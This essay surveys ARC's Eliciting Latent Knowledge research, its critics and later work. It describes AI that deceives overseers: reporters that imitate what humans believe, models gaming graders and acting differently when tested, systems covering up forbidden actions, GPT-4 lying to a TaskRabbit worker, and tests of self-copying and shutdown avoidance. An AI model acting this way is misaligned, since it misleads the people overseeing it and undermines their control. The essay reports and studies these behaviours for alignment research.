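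In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano also considered an idealised person who draws perfect conclusions from what they observe, but only within their own picture of the world. Better training answers might get an AI to imitate this person, but the imitation would still miss anything that the AI's picture contained and the person's did not.

By December, ARC no longer considered the reuse of the AI's knowledge about people the main danger. Even if training prevented that reuse, a model could learn to simulate people from scratch, which might still be simpler than translating. ARC still counted using agreement to fill in part of a model among its most promising approaches. This approach required describing a family of possible translators that excluded the human simulator, and ARC didn't know whether such a family existed.

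### The diamond and the camera

ARC announced the ELK report in a post titled *ARC's first technical report*, and recommended the report as the clearest guide to the problems ARC works on and its method. In the report's main example, an AI called the SmartVault guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show, and the AI carries out the actions whose forecast people would rate highly. Some of those actions would keep a diamond on the screen after a thief had taken the real one.

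Christiano and colleagues wanted to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" To make the problem precise, they supposed that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. The predictor might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while the person might have a single variable for the diamond, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

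A direct translator searches the points in space for the diamond and reports where it is. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the thief leaves a convincing fake and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". But if people train the reporter only on break-ins they can understand, both will get every training question right.

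Harder training questions help only to a limited extent. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. Someone trying to fool the other people exploits number 9 and then supplies the correct answer. An observer who checked only numbers 12, 17 and 90 would get it wrong, and so would a reporter that copied the observer. But a better simulator could check all 100, pass every test of this kind, and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

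AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than getting people to understand it. If so, a competitive method can't rely on people learning to understand everything the network can predict.

### Three penalties and how they fail

A simulator could match any answers people could supply, so Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties based on how a reporter works.

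A penalty for complexity should favour the translator over the simulator only while the predictor's concepts are close to human ones. The translator then needs only a short dictionary between the two sets of concepts, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

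The report illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in this example see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and think in terms of moving objects. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If the patterns are large enough, they take more space to store than the rules people use to predict how the objects move.

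Penalising slow reporters might favour honesty, because a simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole chain of reasoning for each question, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But the penalty can favour the simulator when the predictor is very large. Suppose the simulator needs a million steps whatever the predictor's size, and the predictor has ten trillion variables. If the translator has to consult just one variable in a million, it needs ten million steps.

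The breaker's case is weaker here because some human reasoning is very slow. There might be a set of training questions for which simulating that reasoning takes a lot of computation and translation takes little. Very hard questions won't necessarily have this property, since both reporters could fail on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample the least convincing of those they had discussed so far, and did not rule out the approach.

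The predictor has to calculate that a robbery happens before it can calculate what the camera will show. This suggests penalising reporters that rely on calculations made late in the process. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that tears long afterwards. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the theft happens, while a simulator can't answer until the predictor has calculated whether people will see the tear.

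The breaker responds with a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter is faster than an honest one but fails to report the theft.

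### What would count as a solution

A solution to ELK would have to work for any model that engineers train in the usual way. It would give them a modified model that does its original job about as well, takes about as much computation to train and run, and also answers questions in ordinary language. The modified model must never give an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one.

Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knows". They looked for cases where a model understood a question about something concrete and used the true answer to make good predictions, but gave a different answer. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake would qualify, but replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years would not, because people might disagree about whether it was still the same diamond. The lack of a formal definition mattered little in 2021 because every strategy failed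 in blatant cases, but it would matter more for a proposal that worked in those cases.

ARC thought that honest answers to plain questions might be enough for safety, such as whether people were really alive and well or whether someone had tampered with the cameras. If AI systems could keep people safe, later generations could take their time over harder questions about what they wanted. ARC also hoped to combine a method for getting honest answers with imitative generalisation and amplification to build a reward that even a very powerful AI could safely maximise.

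Christiano put the chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case at about 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. He and his colleagues had at first thought the hard part was finding any training rule that preferred the translator. By December several of their ideas could do that in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle.

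The failed strategies could still be useful in an emergency. If someone had handed ARC a powerful AI with little warning, it would have trained many reporters with different penalties and data, and treated a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A bad reporter would probably give the answer a person would give, so an alarm that no person would have raised was worth taking seriously. ARC thought this might work in situations like the diamond example, but would almost certainly fail once models were large enough to run searches and learning processes internally.

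## The disagreements with MIRI and with experimenters, and what the record shows

Christiano put the odds of solving ELK at about even, which was high by the standards of the people around him. In the April 2021 thread, he gave about a 50 percent chance that someone could develop an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looked on paper as though it should just work. He thought the usual view in his community was closer to "sure doesn't sound like that's going to happen", followed by encouragement to try.

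### MIRI's doubts

Some of the strongest doubts came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in its hiring thread that most MIRI researchers thought ARC's goal was out of reach, at least without "some kind of philosophical breakthrough". *ELK shaving*, a forum post sceptical of the ELK report, quotes Yudkowsky as calling Christiano's schemes "incredibly complicated" and predicting that DeepMind would end the world before any of them could work in practice.

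Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most research neglected what he called the sharp left turn, the point where an AI's abilities suddenly start to work far outside its training while its alignment does not. He compared it to human history, in which technological knowledge grew explosively through culture while genes barely changed. An AI might also gain abilities by a route that its training process can't detect or correct. The reporter that ARC wanted to attach would then face concepts it had never learned to read, and Soares thought its abilities were "liable to fall off a cliff". A reporter that could read those concepts might have to be so capable that people could get one only from an AI that had already made the turn.

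Christiano found this too vague to use. ARC already worried about models that run their own searches or invent new ways to think, and he saw no sign that these were fundamentally harder to handle than ordinary training. He also thought Soares misunderstood the reporter. ARC wanted to update it at every small step of training, starting each time from one that already worked, rather than point a second AI at a finished alien mind. He asked for an example of something an AI might be thinking that would make this approach fail.

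Another reader objected that describing the problem concretely might be the hard part, in which case ARC would only fix the failures it could describe. Christiano replied that cryptographers make communication safer by fixing known attacks, and that a real underlying pattern should show up in particular cases. This is a good defence of working on concrete problems first, but it doesn't give much assurance that the kind of method ARC hoped to produce, one with no known failures, is safe.

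ARC made a modest case in the hiring thread. It said that several approaches looked open, that nobody had clearly described an obstacle that would defeat them all, and that hardly anyone had looked for worst-case algorithms. ARC called its style "algorithm-first" and MIRI's "understanding-first".

### The experimenters' case

Experimenters thought researchers would learn most by aligning the models they had and adapting as problems appeared. In the April thread, Christiano said that people who held this view tended to be more optimistic about how much humans could verify, how alien a model's knowledge would be, and whether an ad hoc approach could work. He thought their intuitions were coherent but that nobody had written them up properly.

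Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, later expressed a similar outlook. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that the team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". It now tried to "directly solve problems" in the way of a good outcome from very capable AI, and used experiments to measure its progress.

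ARC's answer in 2021 was its worst-case method, which could rule out most algorithms without experiments. ARC grants on its website that practitioners may adapt before failures become catastrophic, but argues that adopting scalable methods well in advance would reduce the risk. It also admits that its approach could completely miss strategies that depend on how realistic models are structured. ARC and the experimenters could therefore both be right, with ARC's work serving as insurance in case adaptation fails.

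### Can an algorithm work on paper?

In early 2022, ARC invited other people to propose strategies for ELK, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 per strategy. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom received a total of $70,000. The competition eventually awarded $274,000, about five times what an earlier alignment prize had paid over four rounds, according to LessWrong.

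ARC planned to publish summaries of the proposals together with counterexamples. The competition showed that newcomers could contribute useful ideas, but it didn't produce a solution.

By November 2022 ARC was approaching the problem differently. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the diamond and cameras example again. Suppose a model usually predicts a diamond on the screen because the diamond is in the room. ARC wanted to find an explanation for this pattern in the model's calculations, then check whether it also covered each new prediction. If the model predicted a diamond for some other reason, people would know to be suspicious even if they had never imagined that form of tampering. Mark Xu discussed the idea on the AXRP podcast in July 2023.

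The plan needed an exact account of what an explanation is, so ARC began to study heuristic arguments, which give a best guess instead of a proof. Mathematicians use such an argument to predict that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, about 1 number in 190 would start a twin pair. This density falls so slowly as numbers grow that the expected total has no limit. People can improve this crude estimate. Accounting for the fact that n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd doubles it, and further corrections bring it partly back down.

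ARC hoped to make similar estimates about neural networks, using arguments that people would not need to understand. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) imagined explanations as large and as hard to read as the network itself. Another algorithm would use these explanations to estimate how often the network does something catastrophic.

Neyman and colleagues gave an example in which a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Estimating that by running the network on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million. Such small probabilities matter because a model used a billion times a day would fail a thousand times a day if it failed once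 in a million uses. The example assumes a reliable detector. The researchers acknowledged that a smarter model could learn to fool one, but mostly left that problem for later.

In 2025 ARC organised its research around the "matching sampling principle". According to this conjecture, for any type of network, some method can estimate the network's average behaviour from its internal values at least as well as running it on random inputs can. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic.

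ARC's clearest success with this approach came in May 2026. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, described a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of untrained network, whose weights are still random. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs. It calculates the average, spread and finer statistics of the values in the first layer, then uses those to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the output. For wide networks, this gives a more accurate estimate than sampling does, without running the network. The paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), supports this with proofs and experiments.

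An untrained network has learned nothing, so it has no plans to hide. Hilton compared the result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction, and expected extending it to trained networks to be much harder. Results on small trained networks support this expectation. In *AlgZoo* (2026), Hilton released a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable values, compared with many billions in large language models. The largest model that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32. ARC had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed.

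In June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) reported that ARC did not have a single non-trivial example, fully understood, of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. Winer wrote that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC had mostly set aside anomaly detection, the centre of the 2022 plan, because nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. It had also recently spent very little time on what an AI should be aligned to, and Winer expected it to be years before anyone could test methods for that.

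Winer also described an obstacle that ARC takes seriously. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals anything beyond what the program does with each input. If a finished network could be like that, studying it only after training would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. ARC had said in 2021 that it would learn this kind of lesson from failed attempts.

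### A former researcher's criticism

The most detailed public criticism of the agenda came from David Matolcsi, who had worked on it while he was a researcher at ARC (October 2023 to January 2025). In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), he doubted that the full plan would work, though he thought the research might produce a useful technique.

His main worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training text. ARC can't expect to find the history of the 2008 election in the network, so it has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But ARC then needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact too. If it accepted that, it would miss a model that behaves nicely only to gain power later.

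Trying to explain everything can also waste effort. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity connects them. A search for the best explanation might then use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the model's deception. Matolcsi saw no good plan for directing the search and doubted that a suitable language for explanations was possible.

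A researcher who had returned to ARC, probably Christiano, replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC no longer expected to accept any fact about a pure calculation without an explanation. For example, it should be possible to work out from a chess program how much losing a queen lowers its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a set of games. ARC would learn from observation only facts about the outside world, and would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model. The researcher acknowledged that this made the overall agenda look more ambitious, but argued that ARC would now succeed or fail faster.

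The new answer is clearer, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a trained model of realistic size. As Matolcsi understood it, people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. Christiano's 50 percent in 2021 was the chance that such an algorithm could be developed at all, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that optimism had fallen.

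MIRI's view has held up fairly well so far. After more than five years, ARC has no algorithm that solves ELK, and much of what it lacks is conceptual, including a definition of "mechanistic" and a precise statement of anomaly detection. ARC has also moved closer to the understanding-first style it once contrasted with its own. This does not prove that the goal is impossible. Yudkowsky's remark was partly about time, and on that point ARC's position looks worse. In November 2026 Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By Patel's summary, Christiano thought no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling it, and hoped that AI systems would work out how to control it along the way.

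### Do models learn to look good to their trainers?

Christiano made his public case about the danger at the Hinton Lectures, listed for 9 to 11 November in Toronto (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). He opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). His reasoning was that training rewards models for high scores instead of for really helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

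Evidence from the labs supports much of this. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

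A model that covers up an action is distinguishing between appearing to behave well and behaving well, which is what Christiano feared in 2021. But his human simulator is a more specific idea, a model that answers every question by predicting what a person would believe, even when there is nothing to hide. A model could give deceptive answers about a few forbidden actions and still answer most questions from what it has learned. These incidents are therefore strong evidence that the general problem is real, but weaker evidence that training produces full human simulators.

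Experimenters have had success where they can measure dishonesty. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked its scores on public tests, and tried again. The best methods greatly reduced the failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the best agents.

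This supports the experimenters' claim that people can fix problems as they find them, and suggests that AI could help fix them much faster. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that a public test could detect, and named ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. A lower deception score is reassuring only if the test can detect when the model is lying, and ELK is about cases where nobody can tell.

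We can't yet judge from experiments whether ARC's method works, because ARC has nothing that could compete on a large model. ARC has published an empirical paper on estimating how often language models produce very rare outputs, but it covers only the choice of a single word or word fragment. Meanwhile, Anthropic's interpretability team, like DeepMind's, has moved away from trying to fully understand networks and towards work that should help within 18 months. Both teams know the subject well, so their choices are evidence against ambitious research. That evidence is weaker against ARC, because ARC doesn't need people to understand its explanations.

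Lindsey's reasons for the change partly overlap with Christiano's. Lindsey's team wants better tools for inspecting a model's internal activity because its outputs and written reasoning may stop revealing what it is thinking. Experimenters have reached ARC's problem by observing real models, and they are working on it with partial methods they can use now.

### Did the theory reach the laboratories?

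In 2021, Christiano hoped that laboratories would adopt ARC's methods within a few years. There is no public sign that any leading laboratory trains its models with a method from ARC's theory. Laboratories have used the theory mainly to describe a problem. Chen and colleagues, for instance, working in an Anthropic programme, used ELK as a standard example of a task that people can't easily supervise.

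Laboratories widely adopted RLHF, but Christiano and his colleagues developed it inside OpenAI and DeepMind, years before ARC existed. Its success is a point in favour of working inside the laboratories that build the models.

ARC's evaluation team had more influence from outside. Beth Barnes started ARC Evals in 2022, and OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The team tested whether GPT-4 could gather money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down, and found that the versions it tried could not do these things effectively. In one test, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. The team's work continued at METR after the split.

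ARC Evals shows that a small outside group can get a laboratory to change how it checks a model before release, but it provides little evidence about ARC's theory work. Matolcsi stressed that the two teams worked completely separately and shared an organisation only for convenience.

Christiano himself later worked on testing AI models. In 2024 he joined the US AI Safety Institute, where he led work on AI safety. He later became a senior technical adviser at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he worked on evaluating the most capable models, including for risks to national security. By 2026 he was back at ARC as executive director.

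In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also be a director of the company, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. He joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. He remains a government adviser, and in that role he recuses himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

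In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. In his November interview with Patel, he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and would be significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed.

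Readers of the September statement disagreed about whether Christiano could do much good at OpenAI. One quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a model's release. Another pointed out that much of the danger comes before release, when the company trains a model and runs it internally. A third had resigned from Constellation, the Berkeley office community that houses ARC, and argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field. When asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had never addressed it publicly. He said he held no equity in the company.
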